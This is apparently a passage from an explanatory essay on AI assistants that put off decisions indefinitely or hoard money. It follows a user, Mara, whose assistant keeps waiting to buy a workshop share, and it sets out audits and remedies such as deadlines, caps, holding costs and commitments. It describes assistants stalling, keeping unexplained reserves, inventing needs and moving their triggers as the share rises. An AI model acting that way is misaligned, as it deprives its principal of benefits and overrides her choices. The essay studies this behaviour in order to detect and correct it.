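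The choice of language model affected every outcome the researchers compared. Replacing the usual model with gpt-oss-20b reduced the agents' median wealth by 23 percent. The replacement also failed much more often when it used economic tools, so it is hard to tell whether the models differed in thrift or in skill. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes, although that comparison was small. The researchers tested the cash grant with only one model, so they can't say whether another would have spent more of it.

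### Three explanations for inaction

An agent may fail to act because it lacks the necessary skill, because its training made it cautious, or because its objective rewards it for keeping options open.

Lack of skill is the best-supported explanation. Liu and colleagues improved a model's decisions about when to stop by training it to recognise useful information, and Ding and colleagues did so by giving a model probabilities and letting it reason. Neither group had to make the model care less about keeping options open. The agent in *OptionWorld* misread a rejection, and GPT-5.4 relied on an outdated cash balance. Size alone doesn't provide the skill, since Qwen3.5-9B survived far more often than Qwen3.5-397B, although each model had only a few runs.

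Trained caution could explain some of the same behaviour. GPT-5.4 said it wanted to avoid debt and dilution, as a careful finance director might, and Claude Opus 4.7's results in *AgentAbstain* also fit this explanation. But a model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour, and comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of one part of their training. A better test would compare versions of the same model with and without the training that supposedly made it cautious. The coding task comes closest to this. The model's habit of testing first was present both before and after reinforcement learning, so that round of training didn't create it.

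None of these experiments directly tests the third explanation. The grid-world robot and the coding assistant had objectives based on a person's options, but their tasks gave them no reason to hold back. The agents in the company simulation could hold back at great cost, but nobody rewarded them for keeping a principal's options open. GPT-5.4 didn't act even though its score rewarded cash and selling shares would have brought in money without adding any regular payments.

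Researchers could test this directly with the market stall by training two copies of the same model, one to maximise the number of bundles Mara can still reach and the other to get her what she wants while spending as little time and money as possible. Mara would ask each copy for the apple. If only the first copy left her $2 unspent, the objective would have to be the cause, because both copies would have started with the same skill and caution. If both bought the apple, the first copy might have failed to learn its objective, so the researchers would need to check whether it kept the bundle count high in simpler tasks. They could also vary how much Mara loses by waiting, to see whether a large enough loss would make the first copy buy the apple.

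## How to detect the failures and which rules end them

To find out why her assistant keeps waiting, Mara or an auditor can read its records, ask it questions and compare its answers with what it does, though Mara can't train two copies of it to test the cause. Prudent waiting and indefinite deferral look alike on any one day, but they differ in what the assistant can say about the rest of the wait.

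### Questions for an assistant that is waiting

A prudent assistant can name the value, date or event at which it will act, such as "when the share reaches $100,000" rather than "when things are clearer". The auditor should also ask how likely the trigger is to be met while Mara can still benefit. When waiting cost 1 percent a year, the trigger of about $319,000 was definite, but she had only a 29 percent chance of owning the share by 64. Since a model's stated reasons may not explain its behaviour, it also helps to give the assistant a copy of Mara's records in which the trigger has been met and see whether it buys.

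Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes an agent with an explicit trigger. A small language model works on a problem and can hand it to a larger, more expensive model at any step. In the simplest version, it hands over when its estimate of its own chance of success falls below

q − γ/L + nκ/L

Suppose the larger model has a 90 percent chance of being right (q), handing over costs $1 (γ, gamma), a wrong answer costs $10 (L) and each further step costs 1 cent (κ, kappa). With 50 steps left (n), the small model should hand over if its chance of success is below 85 percent. At the last step, the threshold is 80 percent.

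This agent can't continue forever, because the steps run out. The simple formula ignores what the model might learn from a few more steps, but Shaikh proves that the best policy also has a threshold at every step if the signals about the model's progress are independent. The weak point is the model's estimate of its own chances, since a model that is confidently wrong won't ask for help. Mara's assistant could likewise have a good trigger but feed it bad estimates.

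An assistant that is waiting for news should be able to say what the news is, when it expects it, and which answer would lead to which decision. If Mara would buy the share whatever the council rules, the ruling is no reason to wait. The auditor can also check the assistant's past forecasts. Suppose it gave an 80 percent chance three times in a row that the council would rule by the announced date, and the council missed all three dates. If the forecasts were sound and independent, the chance of three misses would be less than 1 percent, so the assistant's next 80 percent forecast deserves little trust.

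Another bad sign is that the assistant expects its estimate to move in a known direction. If it puts the chance that Mara will enjoy the workshop at 70 percent but expects to put it at 90 percent next year, its estimate should already be 90 percent. Shaikh shows that a properly updated estimate does not change on average. Waiting can still be worthwhile, because new information may move the estimate far enough in either direction to change the decision.

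### The cost of waiting that its behaviour implies

An assistant may not know what figure it is using for the cost of waiting, but an auditor can work backwards from what it does. If it holds off while the share is worth $80,000, its trigger must be higher than that. With the price, volatility and interest rate from Mara's case, the trigger formula then gives the largest cost of waiting that would justify its behaviour:

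| Value at which the assistant still waits | Highest δ that justifies waiting | Benefits lost per year at that value |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 5.8% | $4,700 |
| $120,000 | 3.1% | $3,700 |
| $200,000 | 1.7% | $3,300 |
| $400,000 | 0.8% | $3,100 |

Mara can check these figures without knowing the theory. The auditor asks her whether a year in the workshop is worth more than $4,700 to her. If she says yes, the assistant is waiting for reasons that aren't hers.

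The same method works for money. In the earlier example, Mara's unplanned needs averaged $25,000 but had no upper limit. An assistant that keeps $200,000 for emergencies acts as if an idle dollar cost her less than a hundredth of a cent a year.

### Which need each dollar covers

The auditor can ask for a ledger of the reserve. Each line should give an amount, the need it covers, and the date or event that will release it. "Three months of rent, until Mara has a new job" is a proper entry, but "general flexibility" is not, because it describes the whole balance and would justify any amount.

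The assistant may reserve the same dollars for two needs that are unlikely to arise together, so the ledger entries can add up to more than the balance. Inventing needs is a more serious problem. If the assistant finds a new use for $20,000 in the same week that an old one lapses, the auditor should ask whether Mara ever mentioned the new one. A ledger entry is better evidence of a real need if it was written before the money became free.

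### Triggers that move

A trigger is no use if the assistant raises it whenever the share gets close. Suppose the trigger starts at $100,000. The assistant raises it to $120,000 when the share reaches $95,000, then to $140,000 when the share reaches $115,000.

The trigger formula gives an exact test for this. The trigger depends on the price, the volatility, the interest rate and the cost of waiting, but not on the share's current value, so a rise in that value is no reason to raise the trigger. If the owners raise the price from $50,000 to $60,000, the trigger should rise from $100,000 to $120,000, and the assistant can cite the new price as the reason.

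An assistant that estimates volatility from recent movements may honestly raise its estimate, and therefore its trigger, after the share rises sharply, but it should do the same after a sharp fall. If the trigger goes up only when the share does, volatility is not the real reason. Repeated revisions in one direction are also suspicious, because if increases and decreases are equally likely, the chance of five increases in a row is only about 3 percent.

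The test also applies to dates. If an assistant makes a new twenty-week plan every Monday, its deadline moves back a week each time and never arrives.

### An audit of Mara's assistant

Mara's assistant has waited to buy the share since she inherited the money. An auditor finds that the assistant entered zero for δ, so it has no finite trigger. When asked for one, it says it will buy once the share's value has settled.

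Mara tells the auditor that a year in the workshop is worth $6,400 to her, or 8 percent of the share's value. That puts the trigger at about $69,500, so buying was already right at $80,000. Delay costs her about $4,400 in the first year, which is the $6,400 of benefits less $2,000 of interest on the unspent $50,000.

A long delay loses more, but the loss doesn't grow in proportion to the delay. With δ at 8 percent and a total return of 4 percent, the share's value falls by 4 percent a year on average. Suppose the assistant waits ten years, then buys only if the share is still worth more than its price. That plan is worth about $9,900 today, compared with $30,000 for buying at once.

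Asking Mara what she was missing would have taken a minute, while watching the share's value would not have exposed the mistake in time. The assistant expected growth of 4 percent a year and should have expected a fall of 4 percent, but the share typically moves by 20 percent a year for other reasons. The gap between the two forecasts would take about 25 years to reach twice the usual random deviation.

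The ledger has one valid entry, $40,000 for unplanned needs. The $50,000 for the share doesn't count, because no event will release it if the assistant never buys. That leaves $160,000 with no stated purpose. Buying the share would use $50,000 of this and leave $110,000. If each idle dollar costs Mara 4 cents a year, as in the earlier example, holding that $110,000 costs her another $4,400 a year. She doesn't have to spend it. If she wants a flat within three years, the assistant can add that to the ledger with a date.

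The last step of the audit is to correct δ and see whether the assistant's recommendation changes. If the assistant recalculates and recommends buying the share, it had made an ordinary mistake. If it accepts the new figure and then proposes to wait until Mara has decided about the flat, better information won't be enough, and she needs a rule that limits how long it can wait or how much it can keep.

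### Charging for an open option

A holding cost is a charge for each period in which an option stays open or a dollar stays unspent. Tourinho used one to resolve the paradox in which an owner never extracts any oil. Adkins and Paxson say that later writers have rarely done the same, although changing the size of the charge produces a range of decisions, starting from the standard real-options answer when the charge is zero. A higher charge makes waiting less attractive, so it lowers the trigger for exercising the option.

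For Mara's assistant, the charge would be an entry in its own score, not money taken from her account. Suppose it still believes that δ is zero, but each year of waiting now counts as a loss of h dollars. The right to buy must then grow fast enough to earn 4 percent and cover the charge. The assistant can also give the option up and stop paying, which it will do if the share falls far enough. With F as the value of the right to buy, Mara's figures give

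F = aV + b/V² − h/r

where a and b are constants. At the trigger, F must equal V − I in both value and slope. At the point where the assistant gives up, F must equal zero in both value and slope. If K stands for h/r, the value today of paying the charge forever, these four conditions give

trigger = ⅔ × [K/√(1 − I/K) − (K − I)]

This works only if K is greater than I, so the charge must be more than $2,000 a year:

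| Yearly charge | Buys when the share reaches | Gives up when the share falls to |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | never | $33,000 |
| $2,100 | $159,000 | $35,000 |
| $2,500 | $85,000 | $38,000 |
| $3,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| $4,000 | $61,000 | $43,000 |
| $10,000 | $53,000 | $47,000 |

A charge of $2,000 or less achieves nothing because the assistant counts the interest on the unspent $50,000 as a gain from waiting, and $2,000 only cancels that gain. With a charge of about $2,600, the assistant would buy the share at today's value. A charge of $3,000 brings its trigger close to the correct $69,500, even though its figure for δ is still wrong.

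Holding costs are most useful when a benefit is real but hard to measure, or when the assistant tends to leave it out. They fail if they are set badly. Raising the charge from $2,000 to $2,500 a year moves the trigger from infinity to $85,000. A very high charge makes the assistant buy as soon as there is any gain, and permanently drop an option that might have recovered. If the charge applies to each option separately, the assistant can also reduce the total by abandoning the course and the flat, even if Mara still wants them.

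Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar approach, in which a robot plans as if it had a small chance of breaking down at every step, so that people don't come to depend on it too much. An assistant that plans this way has a reason to finish tasks sooner, as long as Mara would find them harder to do without it.

### Deadlines

A deadline removes the later dates that make waiting attractive. On the last day, the assistant should buy the share only if it is worth more than its price. The deadline ends endless deferral from all four causes, including the assistant's habit of leaving the task to its later self, provided nobody can keep moving the date.

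A deadline costs more when waiting is more valuable. Even an immediate deadline would have cost Mara only $2,000 when δ was 4 percent, but it would have cost her about $22,000 when δ was 1 percent.

Setting the date is hard if nobody knows when the news will come. Computer scientists have a rule for a similar problem, in which a skier must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long she will keep skiing. She should rent until she has paid as much as the skis would have cost, then buy them. In the two-date example, hearing the council's ruling first saved Mara $5,000 on average. If waiting costs her $3,200 a year, she will have lost that much after about nineteen months. If her assistant waits that long and then acts, she will never lose more than twice what she would have lost if it had known the date of the ruling in advance. She has already waited eighteen months, so about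 one month is left.

Deadlines can also force bad decisions. The clearest evidence comes from government departments that lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal spending on purchases in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or nearly 9 percent of the annual total.

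A late rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since a department may sensibly keep a reserve until the year is nearly over, but the quality of the purchases fell too. In Liebman and Mahoney's 2013 version, information technology projects from the end of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a below-average quality rating. One agency could carry unused technology money into the next year, and it had neither the rush nor the drop in quality. A single agency may differ from the others in many ways, but the contrast supports the explanation. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, letting all agencies carry money over produced a gain of up to 13 percent, and partial versions of the policy achieved much of that gain.

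Those agencies had to spend their money by a certain date, whereas Mara's assistant only has to decide by then whether to spend hers. If it decides not to, she keeps the $50,000. She should therefore never lose the money because the deadline passes, and the assistant should be able to extend the deadline only if it can name news that is due soon and Mara agrees.

A deadline is also the wrong remedy for an assistant that already acts too soon, which a minimum wait would help more. *Real option exercise empirical evidence* found that firms acted too soon when they could choose when to start natural-gas projects. On average, they went ahead when a project's net value was $1.25 million, 52 percent below the trigger value in a standard model.

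### Caps on reserves

A cap limits how much the assistant may keep. Anything above it goes back under Mara's direct control or into an investment she has chosen. Chrysler's agreement to return liquid assets above $7.5 billion to its shareholders worked this way. A cap suits fairly predictable needs, and it doesn't require the assistant to admit it is hoarding.

It is safer to set a cap too high than too low. Given the needs and costs that made $40,000 Mara's ideal reserve, keeping $70,000 would cost her an extra $1,000 a year, while keeping $10,000 would cost her an extra $1,800. The cap should also change with her circumstances, because a figure that suits a salaried tenant may be far too low for someone who has just opened a business.

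An assistant under a cap may spend the excess on whatever is available, as federal agencies do in the last week of the year. To prevent this, "release" should mean that Mara again decides what happens to the excess. The cap also has to cover everything the assistant controls. Otherwise the assistant can stay below the limit by moving money into vouchers, prepaid services or another account.

### Minimum payouts

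American law uses a different rule for private foundations, which are charities typically funded by one donor. *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015) requires a foundation to distribute about 5 percent of its net assets each year, excluding assets it uses directly for its charitable work. A foundation with $10 million in investments must therefore pay out roughly $500,000 by the end of the following year.

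If the foundation pays out only $300,000, it owes a tax of 30 percent on the missing $200,000, or $60,000. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, this tax is due for every year or part of a year that the shortfall remains. If the foundation still hasn't made up the difference 90 days after a notice, it owes a further tax of 100 percent of the remaining shortfall, so it can't keep the money.

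The law also lets a foundation count money as paid out if it sets the money aside for a specific project and will spend it within five years. One way to qualify is to show that the project will work better with a reserve than with immediate payment. Any money the project turns out not to need is added to the amount the foundation must distribute. Mara's assistant could treat the deposit for a flat the same way, with a named purpose, a date, and automatic release if she buys something cheaper.

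Other provisions stop foundations from counting transfers that only look like payouts. A gift to an organisation that the foundation controls doesn't normally count, and a gift to another private foundation counts only if the recipient passes the money on by the end of the next year. Otherwise, two foundations could meet the requirement forever by sending the same money back and forth. However, reasonable administrative expenses do count, so a foundation can meet part of the requirement by spending on its own office.

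A minimum payout is most useful when nobody can say how large the reserve should be, because it sets only the pace of spending. For the same reason, it may shrink an oversized reserve slowly or not at all. If the foundation's investments earn 7 percent, its assets will keep growing after it pays out 5 percent. For Mara, 5 percent of the unexplained $160,000 would be $8,000 a year. At 4 percent interest, the balance would shrink by only about 1 percent a year and take roughly seventy years to halve. The rule is designed for institutions that may last for centuries, and it would release the money much too slowly for a 34-year-old.

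The rule doesn't ensure that the payouts are good either. IRS guidance lets a foundation carry any excess forward for five years, which reduces the pressure to spend badly in December. An assistant with a yearly quota would also need to be able to carry excess forward.

### What trust law adds

Trustees also hold money for other people, and English law gives them several duties that limit hoarding. They must manage the property in the beneficiaries' interest, and the Trustee Act 2000 requires them to review the investments from time to time and consider changing them. Trustees can use such a review to improve how they hold the money without ever considering whether to hand it over.

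Beneficiaries have a more direct remedy. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will had left stock to a young man called Vautier, with the dividends to accumulate until he was 25. He asked for all of it at 21, and the court let him have it because nobody else had an interest in the property. An adult entitled to the whole of a trust can therefore usually end it, whatever the person who created it intended. Mara's equivalent is the right to withdraw her money without giving a reason. This protects her well against an assistant that overrules her, but only if she asks for the money.

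The law on accumulation deals with money that no living person can demand. Peter Thellusson, a wealthy London merchant who died in 1797, directed trustees in his will to accumulate the income from most of his fortune until all his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons alive at his death had died, and then to divide it among his descendants. His family challenged the will in *Thellusson v Woodford* and lost. Parliament, alarmed at how large such a fund might grow, passed the Accumulations Act 1800, which restricted accumulation to a few periods, such as 21 years after the death of the person who made the trust.

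Thellusson's own trust continued into the 1850s. By most accounts, litigation and poor management used up so much of the income that his heirs received little more than he had left. England dropped the general restriction for new trusts in 2010 but kept a 21-year limit for charities.

Unlike a cap, a time limit doesn't require anyone to estimate what the reserve is for, but it treats every purpose alike. Under a 21-year limit, Mara's money would more than double at 4 percent, but she would be 55 when it was released. For an assistant, a limit of two or three years would be more sensible, renewed only if Mara asks.

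### Silence and scheduled decisions

Every assistant has a default for when its principal doesn't answer, even if nobody chose it. Usually it keeps waiting, so a missed message has the same effect as a decision to do nothing. Mara could instead have the assistant act if she hasn't replied within a month, for example by moving the money above her cap into a long-term investment or using a free trial at the workshop.

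Defaults work best for actions that are easy to undo. For irreversible ones, the assistant needs good evidence that the user would agree. For the $10,000 course, that means a better than 62.5 percent chance that she will work in the trade. Her silence may lower that estimate, because someone who wanted the course would probably have replied, but she may also be silent because she is ill. An assistant that prefers a particular outcome could ask while she is on a plane, so the waiting period should be long enough for her to see the message.

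Scheduled requests make silence less common. On a fixed date, the assistant asks Mara to choose whether to buy the share, drop it, or wait until a stated day for a stated reason. If Mara is a naive procrastinator, every Monday she would rather leave her application until next week, but she also wants to finish it by then. The assistant should therefore ask on Monday which day next week she will do it, and whether the assistant may hold her to that day.

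How often to ask Mara depends on how much each request bothers her. Suppose she will be ready to decide after two years on average but won't bring it up herself. Each request costs her $20 of attention, and each year of delay after she is ready costs $4,400. If the requests come every T years, they cost $40/T in total, and she waits half an interval on average after becoming ready, which costs $2,200 × T. The total is lowest, at around $600, when T is about 0.13, or seven weeks. Asking once a year would cost about $2,240, nearly all of it from delay. If the requests come too often, though, she may start answering without reading them.

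### Commitments that bind the assistant

None of these rules works if the assistant can suspend it when it should apply. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot that always does what is best by its measure of a person's power does at least as well, and usually better, if it commits in advance to the plan it would have followed anyway. The proof assumes that the robot deals with one perfectly rational person, that she considers possible any action the robot hasn't ruled out, and that her goals don't concern the commitment itself.

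Their argument compares two worlds in which the robot behaves identically but has committed itself in only one. Any plan the person follows works equally well in both. But where the robot is committed, she knows what it will do, so she can choose the best plan for its real behaviour instead of guessing. The commitment therefore can't lower her chances of reaching any goal, or her power, which the robot calculates from those chances.

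Suppose the assistant will buy the share in June if the accounts are sound, and Mara must tell her employer by April whether she wants fewer hours. If she thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that it will buy, she keeps her full hours and has no time for the workshop when the share arrives. If the assistant has bound itself to this plan, she can reduce her hours in April and have time to use the share, even though the assistant buys the same share on the same day in both cases.

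This result doesn't end deferral, because an assistant that would wait forever could commit itself to waiting forever. Mara might still gain from that commitment, because she could stop relying on the assistant and buy the share herself.

A commitment ends the waiting only if it holds the assistant to a plan that it would otherwise abandon. For example, the robot that asks Mara to confirm her order would keep asking if it decided again after each answer. The proof assumes that an unbound robot would later follow the plan that looked best at the start, so it doesn't cover this robot. If the robot would never have stopped asking, binding it to one confirmation raises Mara's discounted chance of getting what she wants from zero to about 0.96.

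A commitment can also bind the assistant to the wrong plan. The workshop may flood in May, or Mara may fall in love with someone in Lisbon. Mara should therefore be able to cancel the commitment, but the assistant should not. Circumstances always change a little, so if the assistant could cancel whenever they changed, it could keep waiting as it did before.

Heitzig and Potham note that a robot often can't explain a complicated plan in full. In one of their examples, the robot labels a few buttons with one plan each, and pressing a button binds it to that plan. It chooses the plans to cover as many of the person's possible goals as it can, with at least one button that serves each of those goals well. Mara's buttons might be to buy the share now, to buy it if the accounts are sound by the end of March and otherwise drop it, or to return the money to her. If every plan has a deadline, no button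 can start another endless wait.
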